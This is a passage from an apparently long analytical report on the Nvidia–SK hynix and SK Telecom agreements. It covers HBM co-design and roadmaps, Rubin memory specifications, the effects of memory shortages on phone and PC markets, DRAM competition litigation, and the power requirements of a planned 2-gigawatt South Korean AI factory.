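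The first candidate is the memory controller, the circuit that decides which data to read and when. At Hot Chips, Samsung estimated that the controller takes up 5–10% of a processor's area, and that moving it to the base die could raise performance by 10–20% because the designer could fill the space with more computing cores (권, 2026, *“HBM을 더 똑똑하게” 삼성 vs “더 높게” SK…핫칩스서 격돌*). SK hynix claims a much larger gain from putting computation in the base die, with language models producing output up to 5.15 times faster (DIGITIMES, 2026, *SK Hynix touts up to 5.15x inference gains with custom HBM*). A gain is plausible because data that never leaves the stack does not have to cross to the GPU, but the 5.15 figure is a best case chosen by the company selling the memory.

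To divide the work like this, the two companies have to start early. Four days after the July signing, 조 (2026) reported in *GPU·HBM 공동 설계…SK하이닉스, 엔비디아와 '코디자인' 한다* that SK hynix would help design HBM from the first stages of a new Nvidia accelerator. If the memory controller is going to move, for example, Nvidia has to know before it designs the GPU. With a standard part, Nvidia could finish the GPU first and then choose a supplier.

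Joint design makes each company more dependent on the other. Nvidia cannot easily replace a stack that does part of its GPU's work. SK hynix, for its part, may have no other buyer for base dies made for Nvidia, which would make a fall in Nvidia's orders more painful than it would be with standard memory. (It could still use the DRAM production lines for something else.)

How much each company relies on the other will depend on who designs the base die. In September, 서 (2026) reported in *엔비디아가 바꾼 HBM 룰…삼성 '수직통합'·SK '개방연합' 격돌* that Nvidia was designing the internal structure of HBM itself. If Nvidia owns the base die design, it could in principle give it to several memory makers and have them compete on the DRAM above it. If the design is largely SK hynix's, Nvidia would find it much harder to switch suppliers. The companies have not said which arrangement they intend.

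### From HBM4 to HBM5

SK hynix began mass-producing and shipping HBM4 in the third quarter of 2026, according to 董. In July, 박 and 권 had reported that the company missed market expectations for the second quarter because some high-value shipments, which they took to be HBM4, had slipped into the second half of the year. By October the company was shipping 12-layer HBM4 on the schedule agreed with its main customers, and 권 and 박 reported that yields (the share of chips that work) were above plan. SK hynix expected HBM4 to overtake HBM3E in shipments and revenue in the fourth quarter.

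A taller, 16-layer HBM4 stack may follow. SK hynix said at Hot Chips that the stack was in customer qualification, when a buyer tests whether a part is good enough to use. It would hold 48 GB with the same DRAM chips.

HBM4E reaches 48 GB with 12 layers because each of its DRAM chips holds 4 GB instead of 3. It is also faster, at up to 16 billion bits a second per connection, according to Semicon Leaders Asia's *SK hynix Ships HBM4E Samples to Customers, Advancing Next-Generation AI Memory Development*. At that speed, its 2,048 connections would carry about 4.1 TB/s in total, which matches the "4 TB/s" in the headline of *SK Hynix Previews HBM4E Memory at Computex* (Mujtaba, 2026). If SK hynix can make the stacks in volume at that speed, each would have about 70% more bandwidth than a stack on today's Rubin GPU. The company also says HBM4E is over 20% more power-efficient than the previous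 generation and has 17% better heat resistance than HBM4. It plans to start mass production in 2027.

For HBM5, SK hynix is developing hybrid bonding, which joins the chips' surfaces directly instead of with solder bumps. As stacks hold more chips, each DRAM chip has to be thinner, and thin chips warp more easily. Removing the bumps leaves room for thicker chips in a stack of the same height. SK hynix also expects hybrid bonding to let it place connections 18 micrometres apart or less and remove heat more easily. It is separately working on a design it calls IHBM, with thermal resistance at least 30% lower.

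SK hynix has presented hybrid bonding as the key to stacks of 20 or more layers. Micron's designer said that 16 layers looked feasible but that 20 would still involve many unsolved problems, including heat, mechanical strength and yield. For now, Nvidia is reportedly asking for shorter stacks. At the SK AI Summit in November 2025, SK hynix presented a roadmap that placed HBM5 between 2029 and 2031.

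### Why Nvidia may accept slower and shorter stacks

Nvidia's bandwidth target for Rubin rose steeply before it fell. Tom's Hardware described an early plan for about 13 TB/s per GPU. By January 2026 Nvidia had raised the figure to about 22 TB/s, with a final increase of 10%, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA upgrades Vera Rubin HBM4 bandwidth by 10%* (2026). SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, attributed the higher target to competition with AMD's coming GPU. To reach it, Nvidia asked memory makers for speeds well above the JEDEC standard. SemiAnalysis understood that they were struggling to do so and expected the first shipments to reach closer to 20 TB/s.

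Nvidia's preliminary datasheet from June 2026 still listed a bandwidth of 22 TB/s, but its product page now lists 19.2 TB/s, 13% less. *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (Amir, 2026) and *Für Vera Rubin* (Schilling, 2026) reported the reduction in October. In the example above, the reduction lowers the maximum from 110 tokens a second to 96. Nvidia did not change its figures for the GPU's computing power, so the GPU will wait for data a little more than planned.

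The obvious explanation is that memory makers could not produce enough stacks at the higher speed. DRAM chips from the same production line vary in speed, so more of them pass the test when the requirement is lower. The new figure is also close to what SemiAnalysis predicted. However, Nvidia simultaneously reduced the bandwidth of NVLink, its own connection between GPUs, from 3.6 to 3 TB/s. HBM cannot explain that reduction, so Nvidia probably had other difficulties too. Even at the reduced speed, Rubin's memory is almost 50% faster than in the early plan.

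The second change is to the height of the memory stacks. In August, *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight* (Wang, 2026) reported that Nvidia had asked Samsung and SK hynix for a larger share of 8-layer HBM4 for Vera Rubin, to gain more flexibility in dealing with heat, packaging yields and scarce memory. In September, *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, 2026) reported a similar move from 12 layers to 8 for Rubin Ultra, the GPU that Nvidia plans to launch in the second half of 2027.

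Nvidia had not settled Rubin Ultra's specification in August. It was testing at least three versions, with 8 or 12 layers of either HBM4 or HBM4E, according to a report by the American news site The Information that 권 (2026) relayed in *HBM 공급난에 엔비디아·AMD 사양 조정…삼성·SK 몸값 더 오르나*. The capacities in the table are calculated from the 3 GB and 4 GB chips described above. The last column assumes eight stacks per GPU, as on today's Rubin.

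| Stack | DRAM chips | Capacity of one stack | Capacity of eight stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-layer HBM4 | 12 × 3 GB | 36 GB | 288 GB |
| 8-layer HBM4 | 8 × 3 GB | 24 GB | 192 GB |
| 12-layer HBM4E | 12 × 4 GB | 48 GB | 384 GB |
| 8-layer HBM4E | 8 × 4 GB | 32 GB | 256 GB |

Some of the reported samples had 192 GB or 256 GB, which is what eight of the shorter stacks would hold. Nvidia had originally announced up to 1 terabyte for each Rubin Ultra GPU. Going from 12 layers to 8 removes only a third of the capacity, so if both figures describe the same kind of GPU, Nvidia must also be considering far fewer stacks on each one. Using fewer stacks would reduce its need for memory much more than using shorter ones.

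SK hynix discussed the move to fewer layers on its October earnings call without naming Nvidia. It said customers want to build as many AI systems as they can from a limited supply of HBM, and shorter stacks let them build more. For example, 192 DRAM chips are enough for two GPUs with eight 12-layer stacks each, or three GPUs with eight 8-layer stacks each. SK hynix said its view of long-term HBM demand had not changed, because newer chips hold more data, which makes up for much of the loss.

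The company's example was a customer that moves from 12-layer HBM4 to 8-layer HBM4E, which cuts capacity by only 11%, from 36 GB to 32 GB a stack. That comparison makes the loss look small, because Nvidia had planned to use 12-layer HBM4E in Rubin Ultra. Compared with that plan, capacity falls by a third, from 48 GB to 32 GB.

Shorter stacks have some advantages for SK hynix. They are easier to make, and a customer that wants the same total capacity has to buy more of them, each with its own base die and packaging. SK hynix said that it had already allowed for this in its production plans and that profit depends on prices, yields and costs as well as the number of layers.

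It is less clear whether Nvidia will return to taller stacks when memory is plentiful again. If it is using shorter ones only because it cannot get enough DRAM, it should go back to taller stacks and buy more memory per GPU. But Wang's September report gave rising memory costs as a reason, and a customer that has learned to manage with less may keep doing so unless prices fall. Both explanations are probably partly true, though SK hynix has an obvious interest in the first.

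A shorter stack reduces capacity more than speed. An 8-layer stack has the same 2,048 connections as a 12-layer one, so it can deliver data just as quickly. The 200 GB model in the example would still fit on a 256 GB GPU, but it would leave only 56 GB for users' conversations instead of 88 GB. It would not fit on a 192 GB GPU, so the operator would have to compress it or split it between two GPUs.

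### Memory for processors, PCs and robots

The June agreement also covers memory for the Vera processor, PCs with Nvidia's RTX Spark chip and Jetson Thor robot computers. Nvidia's datasheet for Vera lists up to 1.5 terabytes of LPDDR5X, a low-power DRAM used in phones, on small replaceable modules called SOCAMM. Tech Times reported that SK hynix would supply HBM4 for all three products, but the companies did not say so, and the report is wrong about Vera.

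LPDDR5X is much slower than HBM. Vera's LPDDR5X delivers up to 1.2 TB/s, a sixteenth of what a Rubin GPU gets from its HBM4, so the 200 GB model would produce at most 6 tokens a second from it. But Vera has five times as much LPDDR5X as one GPU has HBM. Vera prepares data and runs ordinary programs, including the tools that AI agents use, and the GPU can also reach Vera's memory over a fast link. That memory therefore suits data that must be quickly accessible but that the GPU does not need for every token.

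The companies have not specified the memory for RTX Spark or Jetson Thor. Low-power DRAM seems much more likely than HBM, since PCs and robots have limited power and have to be fairly cheap. These products would widen the range of memory SK hynix sells to Nvidia. The Vera business is the most immediate, as SK hynix told investors in October that it was increasing sales of SOCAMM modules for AI servers.

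### Nvidia software in SK hynix's factories

SK hynix is also using Nvidia's software to design and make its chips. In their June announcement, the two companies said some of this was already in use. SK hynix simulates how manufacturing steps shape a transistor and how the transistor then behaves, and it calculates how to project circuit patterns accurately onto a wafer. Nvidia's CUDA-X libraries let such simulations and calculations run on GPUs. Its PhysicsNeMo software trains AI models to imitate slow physics simulations, so engineers can try many more designs before making a test wafer.

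The factory software is at an earlier stage. SK hynix is using Nvidia's Omniverse software to develop "digital twins", detailed 3D simulations of its plants. For example, it could use them to plan routes for the robots that carry materials, before it changes anything in the real building. The eventual aim is a factory that runs itself. The companies are still "exploring" ways to have AI agents study factory data and help with manufacturing decisions.

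The October 2025 plan also included a cloud, operated by SK Telecom with more than 2,000 Nvidia GPUs, that would run SK hynix's digital twins and AI agents, among other things (NVIDIA, 2025). The companies expected the software to speed up both chip simulations and the start of production at new plants, but published no measurements in either announcement. Even a modest gain would be valuable to SK hynix while it is short of capacity.

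## What does the deal mean for other memory makers and buyers?

SK hynix, its Korean rival Samsung Electronics, and the American company Micron make almost all the world's HBM. SK hynix earned half of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, but Samsung was catching up quickly and may have passed it in the third.

| Maker | Share of HBM revenue, first quarter | Share, second quarter | Bernstein's estimate of third-quarter HBM revenue |
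|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | 58% | 50% | $7.6 billion |
| Samsung | 21% | 33% | $8.7 billion |
| Micron | 21% | 18% | None reported |

The research firm Counterpoint estimated the Korean makers' shares. Its estimates appear with the investment bank Bernstein's in 권 (2026), *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. Micron's share comes from EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026).

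Bernstein used South Korea's export statistics, crediting Samsung with HBM exports from South Chungcheong province, where Samsung packages its stacks, and SK hynix with those from North Chungcheong and Gyeonggi. Exports from SK hynix's two provinces nearly doubled between August and September, so a few weeks' difference in when stacks left the country or when SK hynix recorded the sale could change which company ranked first.

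The two firms also seem to disagree about the second quarter. Bernstein estimated that HBM revenue then grew by 33% at Samsung and 11% at SK hynix, which implies nearly level second-quarter revenues of about $6.5 billion and $6.8 billion. Counterpoint had SK hynix ahead by half. If Counterpoint's second-quarter shares and Bernstein's growth rates are both right, SK hynix was still comfortably ahead in the third quarter. I think the evidence that Samsung grew faster is fairly solid, but it is unproven that Samsung overtook SK hynix.

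Samsung gained partly because SK hynix was late with HBM4, which Samsung began shipping in February. In June, TrendForce said problems with the data signals in SK hynix's chip had delayed customer approval and pushed full production into the third quarter. SK hynix may now recover somewhat, since it has raised its target for HBM4 yields. UBS still expects Samsung to lead narrowly in 2027, with 41% of HBM shipments measured in bits, against 39% for SK hynix.

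None of this contradicts Huang's promise in June that SK hynix would remain Nvidia's largest memory partner. Bernstein estimated sales to all customers, while Huang was speaking only of Nvidia's purchases, which also include other kinds of memory. But Huang made the promise while standing next to Chey, and he did not say what share of Nvidia's orders SK hynix would get.

### Nvidia's other suppliers

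Samsung also supplies Nvidia with HBM4, which 박 reported in June it had recently begun doing. In August, Wang reported that Nvidia was asking both Korean makers for shorter stacks for Vera Rubin. Micron's role is less clear. 정 named it among the companies whose long-term contracts account for much of Nvidia's supply commitments, but that does not show how much HBM4, if any, it sells for Vera Rubin. Nvidia has not published how it divides its orders.

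There are no published terms for an Nvidia agreement with Samsung like the one with SK hynix. On the day Huang and Chey spoke to reporters in Seoul, Huang was also due to meet Samsung's chip chief, Jun Young-hyun, in private. The industry expected them to discuss more HBM4 and a long-term contract, according to 박. By then, Samsung had reportedly signed many long-term agreements with large cloud companies, which some observers thought could be worth hundreds of trillions of won (100 trillion won is about $76 billion). Samsung's big announcement at the San Francisco summit in July was with Broadcom.

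Nothing that Nvidia or SK Group has published makes their deal exclusive. The July release promises Nvidia a "stable" supply, which doesn't rule out buying from other memory makers, and SK hynix has other long-term customers.

Nvidia has good reasons to keep several suppliers. SK hynix cannot meet all the demand for its HBM, and its trouble with HBM4 would have hurt Nvidia much more if Samsung had not already been shipping. A second supplier also gives Nvidia a little bargaining power, though not much while every maker is short of capacity.

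Committing to one maker also helps Nvidia secure its supply of HBM. TrendForce said that when SK hynix's HBM4 was delayed, the company moved some of its capacity to server and low-power DRAM. This made sense for SK hynix because ordinary DRAM was more profitable, but a company that needs HBM would want to prevent it. A contract with set volumes and deposits makes such a shift less likely. The joint design work described earlier also requires Nvidia to choose a partner years before it needs the chips.

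The deal probably matters less to Samsung and Micron than its size suggests. If Nvidia reserves a large part of SK hynix's output, SK hynix will have less to sell to other customers, who will have to buy from its rivals. The deal would hurt those rivals more in a glut, when Nvidia would have to keep buying from SK hynix and could cut its orders from other suppliers first.

HBM is also a smaller part of the memory business than its publicity suggests. In TrendForce's third-quarter figures for all DRAM, reported in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026), Samsung led with $72.8 billion in revenue, followed by SK hynix with $55.3 billion and Micron with $39.8 billion. Combined with Bernstein's estimates, these figures put HBM at only about 12% of Samsung's DRAM revenue and 14% of SK hynix's. Smaller makers are also doing well. Nanya of Taiwan increased its DRAM revenue by 60% in one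 quarter by selling older types that the big three had largely stopped making.

### Less memory for phones and PCs

HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as standard DRAM. The capacity used to make the 288 GB of HBM4 on one Rubin GPU could therefore make about 864 GB of standard DRAM, enough for 54 laptops with 16 GB each. AI servers also use a lot of standard DRAM, so they compete with phones and computers for both wafer capacity and finished DRAM chips.

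The market research firm IDC said in its 2 December 2026 forecast that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of the available DRAM and flash memory capacity (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). Some of that half may not go to AI, because phone makers can sign supply agreements too.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones shipped | 1.27 billion | 1.09 billion (−14.0%) | 953 million (−12.6%) |
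| Average smartphone price | about $455 | about $585 (+28.7%) | $682 (+16.5%) |
| PCs shipped | about 296 million | 255 million (−13.9%) | 227 million (−11.2%) |

The figures marked "about" are calculated from IDC's percentages. PC prices should rise by 15.7% in 2027. Part of the fall in phone sales has already happened. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports third-quarter shipments of 255.3 million.

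Shipments of cheap phones are falling fastest. Manufacturers shipped 533 million phones priced below $200 in 2025, and IDC expects about 180 million in 2027. It had previously forecast 285 million for that year, according to 凤凰网's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026). The average phone price rises when cheap models leave the market, so its increase overstates how much more a buyer will pay for the same phone. IDC still expects every major brand to raise prices by 10–30%.

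Apple is much less affected than Android phone makers. IDC expects iPhone shipments to fall by 2.8% in 2027, compared with 15.8% for Android phones, which account for roughly 90% of the lost sales. Memory is a larger part of the cost of a cheap phone, and its maker has less profit to absorb higher memory prices.

### How much of this is due to the SK deal?

The memory shortage began before the deal. In December 2025, IDC (2025) described how memory makers had moved production from consumer electronics to HBM and high-capacity server memory. Thurrott's *IDC Says Global Memory Shortage Could Tank PC and Smartphone Sales* quotes IDC's concern that this might be a "potentially permanent, strategic reallocation" of wafer capacity.

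IDC's forecasts allow a rough check of the deal's effect on smartphone shipments. In February 2026, four months before Nvidia and SK hynix announced anything about long-term supply, IDC (2026) expected shipments to fall by 12.9% that year. Its December figure is 14.0%, so IDC had forecast almost all of the decline before the deal.

The forecast for 2027 worsened from 1.9% growth in February to a 12.6% fall in December. Memory makers signed many long-term agreements between those dates, which could be part of the reason. But SK hynix alone signed with 14 customers, and North American cloud companies ordered extra server memory even after finishing negotiations on their long-term contracts, according to 박. There is no good way to separate the effect of Nvidia's agreement from the effects of these other orders and contracts.

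If Bernstein is right, SK hynix's third-quarter HBM revenue from all customers was about 4% of world DRAM revenue. HBM takes up a larger share of factory capacity than of revenue because it has been earning less per wafer than ordinary DRAM. Even so, one customer's HBM contract can explain only a small part of a worldwide shortage.

Nvidia would have wanted this memory even without a long-term agreement, and HBM is so scarce that another AI company would have taken whatever Nvidia left. So for now, the deal mostly affects which AI company gets the memory and makes little difference to how much is left for phones.

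The Korean data centres have probably used little of this memory so far, because SK Telecom does not plan to open the first until 2027. If it builds the full 2 gigawatts, with 800,000 to a million GPUs, their HBM would take as much factory capacity as the memory for 43 to 54 million laptops. That is a lot for one project, though spread over several years it is modest beside the 227 million PCs that IDC expects companies to ship in 2027 alone. (The estimate leaves out the low-power DRAM attached to the Vera processors, which would add considerably to it.)

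### Who gains when supply is reserved

The case for long-term contracts is that they make building factories less risky. If they are part of the reason SK hynix is speeding up construction, everyone who buys memory eventually benefits, including people who never use an Nvidia GPU.

I find this plausible, but it is hard to tell how much the contracts add, because SK hynix's current profits are already a strong reason to expand. The new factories also won't help soon. SK hynix expects limited supply to hold DRAM market growth to about 25% in 2027, according to 董. IDC expects memory makers to give new capacity to AI and other servers first, with no relief for device makers until the second half of 2028.

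Reserving supply for some buyers makes the shortage worse for the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that makers can produce 100 units of memory and customers want 120. If everyone shares the shortage equally, each customer gets 17% less than it wants. If buyers with contracts have reserved 50 units and receive all of them, the rest want 70 and get 50, a cut of 29%, even though total production is the same.

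Long-term contracts can also push price increases onto buyers without them. TrendForce estimates that price caps in these contracts now cover about half of DRAM purchases. It expects contract prices for ordinary DRAM to rise another 10–15% in the fourth quarter, a slower rise than in the third, partly because of the caps and partly because PC and phone makers can hardly afford more. Some of those makers presumably have long-term contracts too. But a small manufacturer that cannot pay a deposit or promise five years of orders must buy from the remaining supply, as must a small company developing an AI chip to compete with Nvidia's.

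Until 2028 or so, the evidence mostly supports the more pessimistic view. Whether the contracts look better after that depends on what happens when AI demand slows. The old quarterly contracts let a maker turn quickly back to phones and PCs, but five-year agreements would keep some capacity reserved for AI customers until they renegotiated. *Think PC prices are bad now?* (Hunt, 2026) reports that IDC doubts PC sales would rebound even if AI demand cooled, and these longer agreements may be one reason.

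### Competition cases

No competition authority appears to have opened a case about the Nvidia–SK deal. The closest legal challenge is a private lawsuit over ordinary DRAM, filed in California on 25 June against Samsung, SK hynix and Micron by consumers and other buyers of products containing the chips. The plaintiffs allege that the makers used the move to HBM as a pretext for cutting the supply of ordinary DRAM, as reported in 권 (2026), *삼성·SK하이닉스·마이크론, 美서 D램 가격담합 집단소송 휘말려*.

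The buyers have to show that the three makers agreed to cut supply, because it is legal for each maker to do so for its own reasons. They argue that in a competitive market at least one maker would have produced more and taken sales from the others. TechSpot's *Samsung, Micron, and SK Hynix are accused of conspiring* (2026) also reports their claim that all three began sending customers nearly identical questionnaires about their planned DRAM use at almost the same time.

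The makers called the suit a "repackaged version" of one that a federal appeals court had already rejected, according to Law360's *Samsung, Other Chipmakers Want Price-Fixing Suit Tossed*. Judge Noël Wise disagreed in November and let the suit proceed, according to LitNews' *Judge Refuses to Dismiss DRAM Supply Conspiracy Suit Against Samsung, SK Hynix* (2026). At this stage a judge decides only whether the allegations, if true, would plausibly amount to a conspiracy, so the buyers still have to prove them.

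Samsung and SK hynix were among the makers that pleaded guilty to fixing DRAM prices between about 1998 and 2002, but the three companies defeated a similar suit filed in 2018. SK hynix reportedly decided to move capacity from HBM to server and low-power DRAM this year. That is some evidence against the claim that HBM was a pretext for restricting the supply of ordinary memory, though little of the memory from that shift may have reached consumers.

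South Korean prosecutors are investigating alleged price-fixing in a neighbouring market, the small chips that link processors to memory. On 15 July they raided the local operations of Rambus, Montage and Renesas (Hsiao, 2026, *Korean prosecutors raid Rambus, Montage, and Renesas*). These companies supply parts for memory modules and are not parties to the Nvidia–SK deal.

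## Can a 2-gigawatt AI factory be built and powered in South Korea?

SK Telecom could plausibly open a small AI factory in 2027, but it is unlikely to have 2 gigawatts running before the early 2030s. South Korea produces enough electricity for a project of this size, but bringing a gigawatt or more to a single site is much harder. It requires a very large substation, spare transmission capacity and permission to connect to the grid. SK Hyper, the subsidiary that must arrange this, has existed only since July 2026.

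### What would fill the buildings

Nvidia sells Vera Rubin systems as complete racks, which are cabinets a little taller than a person. The main version, the NVL72, holds 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera processors. NVLink connects the 72 GPUs so they can run one large AI model together, much like a single processor. A separate, slower network connects the racks to each other and to storage. Shilov expected the 2-gigawatt project to need thousands of these racks.

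He gave the power rating of one rack as 166 to 240 kilowatts (kW), while a rack of ordinary servers might draw 10 kW. Nearly all of that power turns into heat. Removing 200 kW with a coolant that warms by 10°C takes about 17 cubic metres of air or 5 litres of water a second. Fans cannot practically push that much air through one cabinet, so Nvidia designed the rack for liquid cooling. Pumps circulate the liquid through pipes between metal plates on the chips and heat exchangers, which pass the heat to coolers outside. A building designed for air-cooled servers usually lacks the pipes and heavy power cables for this, and sometimes its floor is too weak, which limits how far SK Telecom can reuse its older data centres.

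With the DSX blueprint, SK Telecom does not have to design all of this from scratch. DSX covers the computing hardware, the building's systems and how the operator runs them, and it uses equipment from Nvidia and its partners. In their June announcement, Nvidia and SK Telecom described two pieces of DSX software. DSX OS manages the machines over their working life, automates checks for faults, and lets several customers share one site. MaxLPS is meant to produce as many tokens as possible from each megawatt.

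MaxLPS matters because the grid connection sets a fixed limit on power. The companies did not explain how the software works, but one common method is to install more GPUs than the site could run at full power and run each one slightly below its maximum. A chip uses a disproportionate amount of electricity to reach the last few per cent of its speed, so a larger number of slightly slower GPUs can produce more tokens from the same supply. The operator has to buy the extra GPUs, which increases Nvidia's sales.

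### How many GPUs would 2 gigawatts run?

Shilov thought it impossible to estimate the number of GPUs with any accuracy, because SK Telecom has not said which version of the rack it will use or how much power the rest of the site will need. A rough range is still possible. Operators measure the second quantity by dividing the power of the whole site by the power of its computing equipment. A ratio of 1.2 is a reasonable assumption for a new liquid-cooled site, and 200 kW is near the middle of the range for a rack:

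2,000,000 kW ÷ 1.2 ÷ 200 kW per rack ≈ 8,300 racks

8,300 racks × 72 GPUs ≈ **600,000 GPUs**

The companies and the Korean government have used ratios that give much higher numbers. The first three rows of the table use the rack ratings with the same overhead of 1.2, and the other rows scale up figures for particular Korean projects.

| Basis | Site power per GPU | GPUs in 2 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Rack of 240 kW | 4.0 kW | 500,000 |
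| Rack of 200 kW | 3.3 kW | 600,000 |
| Rack of 166 kW | 2.8 kW | 720,000 |
| Korean official: 2 million GPUs for 5 GW | 2.5 kW | 800,000 |
| NAVER in Sejong: about 100,000 GPUs for 200 MW | 2.0 kW | 1,000,000 |
| SK in Ulsan: about 60,000 GPUs for 103 MW | 1.7 kW | 1,170,000 |

The NAVER ratio of 2 kW per GPU seems too low for Vera Rubin racks at full power, although Nvidia gave it for a site "built on the NVIDIA Vera Rubin platform". It would allow a rack of 72 GPUs only 144 kW, even if cooling used no electricity, and Shilov's lowest rating is 166 kW. The ratio better fits Nvidia's previous generation, Blackwell, whose racks draw roughly 120 to 140 kW, or 2.0 to 2.3 kW per GPU with overhead included. Nvidia may have used an old rule of thumb, part of NAVER's site may hold Blackwell GPUs, or NAVER may plan to run its GPUs below full power. The Ulsan figure dates from 2025, so it presumably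 assumes an older generation too.

A better estimate for 2 gigawatts of Vera Rubin systems running at full power is therefore 600,000 GPUs rather than a million. Even that may be too high, since the calculation leaves no power for storage or for the network between racks. The HBM for 600,000 GPUs would take as much factory capacity as the memory for about 32 million laptops, compared with 43 to 54 million on the official ratios.

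Much of the site may never hold Vera Rubin systems, though. Rubin Ultra is due well before SK Telecom's largest sites open, and a company filling a hall in 2030 will want whatever Nvidia is selling then. Recent generations have drawn more power per GPU and done far more computing with it, so the site could end up with well under 600,000 GPUs but more computing capacity.

### SK Telecom's 15-gigawatt programme

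The 15-gigawatt plan that SK Telecom announced on 5 July 2026 starts from the project in Ulsan, an industrial city on the southeast coast. SK is building the project with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business.

| Stage | Capacity | Location | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Ulsan building | About 40 MW | Ulsan | November 2027 |
| Rest of the first Ulsan project | 103 MW in total | Ulsan | February 2029 |
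| Ulsan expansion | About 1 GW in total | Ulsan | No firm date |
| First phase of the larger plan | 5 GW | Several regions | In stages from 2029 |
| Whole plan | Up to 15 GW | Across South Korea | 2035 |

In the July plan, SK Telecom proposed a total of 5 gigawatts, with more than 2 gigawatts in the southeastern Gyeongsang region, including Ulsan, and another gigawatt in Jeolla in the southwest. That left nearly 2 gigawatts without a region. When it set up SK Hyper later that month, SK Telecom added a gigawatt-class site in Chungcheong, in the middle of the country, which may account for part of the remainder.

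The 2035 date is also ambiguous. SK Telecom said it would "commence sequential expansion toward a total capacity of 15 GW in 2035". This probably means it hopes to reach 15 gigawatts that year, but it could mean that expansion beyond the first 5 gigawatts would begin then. Either way, SK Telecom said that reaching 15 gigawatts would depend on market demand.

The Ulsan expansion is the most advanced part. When SK broke ground there, it signed a memorandum with the city that covered growth to a gigawatt, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Groundbreaking Ceremony Held for 'SK AI Data Center Ulsan'*. In November 2025, SK Telecom (2025) made a gigawatt at Ulsan part of its public strategy, hoping to copy the model elsewhere. Jo Jungmin, the head of its subsidiary SK Broadband, had earlier said, "If it were only 100MW, we would not have come to Ulsan," according to The Asia Business Daily's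 *Ulsan, the 'Home of SK'...Laying the Groundwork for a Quantum Leap*.

Only one 100-megawatt project was under construction in Ulsan when Chey told reporters in September 2026 that Ulsan had "almost come all the way to 900 megawatts", as quoted by Lee (2026) in *SK chairman says Ulsan AI data center expansion nearing 900 megawatts*. He was talking about a planned addition of 900 megawatts, which would bring the original 100 up to a gigawatt, as 김 (2026) made clear in *최태원 "울산 AI데이터센터 900MW 확대 상당히 진척…곧 발표 가능"*. He meant that preparations for the expansion, including talks with large technology companies, were nearly complete.

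### What SK Hyper has to do first

SK Hyper, a wholly owned subsidiary of SK Telecom, is responsible for finding sites, building and running substations, and signing up customers. Its 750 billion won budget is for this early work, since it would cover only about 1% of what SK Telecom thinks one gigawatt of data centres may cost.

On its August earnings call, SK Telecom (2026) described land and power as prerequisites of the business. These come first because a large customer needs to know when a site will have electricity before it commits to renting it, and lenders want to see a committed customer before they finance buildings. A company that already holds land with a working substation can give customers an opening date, which a company with only a plan cannot do.

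The finance chief, Park Jong-seok, also said that SK Hyper was independent of the data-centre projects under way at SK Broadband. SK Telecom created SK Hyper for the 15-gigawatt programme and gave it its own staff. The new company planned to start with Ulsan and negotiate with potential customers there, so in August the gigawatt expansion did not yet have all its tenants.

Neither SK Telecom nor Nvidia has said where their 2-gigawatt AI factory would be located. In the 5 July plan, SK Telecom said it would start operating an AI factory in 2027 and expand it to gigawatt scale, but did not link it to a region. The Nvidia project probably overlaps with the first 5 gigawatts, because a company with a 15-gigawatt programme would have little reason to find another 2 gigawatts outside it. The southeastern cluster is about the right size for the project.

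That cluster may not be filled with Nvidia systems, however. SK Telecom wants to attract global technology companies to it, and some of them design their own AI processors, such as AWS's Trainium chips. If AWS or a similar customer takes most of the Ulsan expansion, SK Telecom will need more land and power elsewhere to reach 2 gigawatts with Nvidia.

### Which factory would open in 2027?

SK Hyper's sites will not open before 2029, which is too late for the first AI factory. SK Telecom therefore has to put it in an existing data centre or one that SK is already building, and Ulsan is the obvious candidate.

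Construction has begun in Ulsan. SK Broadband acquired the land, which is in an industrial complex, from another SK company. The Asia Business Daily's *SK and AWS to Build Multi-Trillion-Won Data Center in Ulsan* reported that the plot covers 36,000 square metres, about five football pitches, and that SK would break ground in August 2025. Chey inspected the works in September 2026.

The Ulsan project also resembles the factory of more than 50,000 GPUs that SK Group and Nvidia announced in October 2025, and the two are probably the same site. Ulsan is to have about 60,000 GPUs, and the first phase of the announced factory was also scheduled for late 2027. Fifty thousand Blackwell GPUs would need 100 to 117 megawatts, close to Ulsan's full capacity.

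But the intended users differ. SK is building the Ulsan site with AWS, which rents computing to customers under its own name. The October factory was mainly for SK's own companies, and the June one is for a cloud that SK Telecom will run. Digital Today listed Ulsan and a site that SK is developing with OpenAI in the southwest as separate projects that would add to what SK learned from the Nvidia factory. SK and AWS could share a building, or SK Telecom could use a later one at Ulsan, but then the Nvidia part might miss its 2027 target.

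It could also go elsewhere. SK Telecom already earns revenue from a data centre in Pangyo, south of Seoul, and started building another in Seoul in May 2026. The Seoul building would have to be finished in about nineteen months to open in 2027, which is fast. Installing a few hundred racks in an existing building may be easier, if SK Telecom can install the liquid cooling.

Wherever it is built, the 2027 factory will probably be small. The whole first building at Ulsan could run about 12,000 Vera Rubin GPUs or 20,000 Blackwells, and would provide about 2% of the planned 2 gigawatts. SK Telecom may well start with Blackwells and phase in Vera Rubin, as 장 (2026), in *SK텔레콤·엔비디아, AI 팩토리 내년 가동 [엔비디아와 AI협력]* reported in June. NVIDIA's July release does not rule this out.

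### Enough electricity, in the wrong places

South Korea's electricity demand peaked at about 97 gigawatts in August 2024, and another 2 gigawatts would add about 2% to that. The project's share of annual consumption would be higher because a data centre runs day and night. At full power for a year, it would use 17.5 terawatt-hours, or about 3% of the roughly 550 terawatt-hours the country used in 2024. This is a large amount for one project, but the national system could absorb it over several years.

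The full 15 gigawatts would be much harder to power. At full power, it would use about 131 terawatt-hours a year, nearly a quarter of what the whole country used in 2024. SK Telecom would need many new power stations, and South Korea seems unlikely to be able to build them all by 2035.

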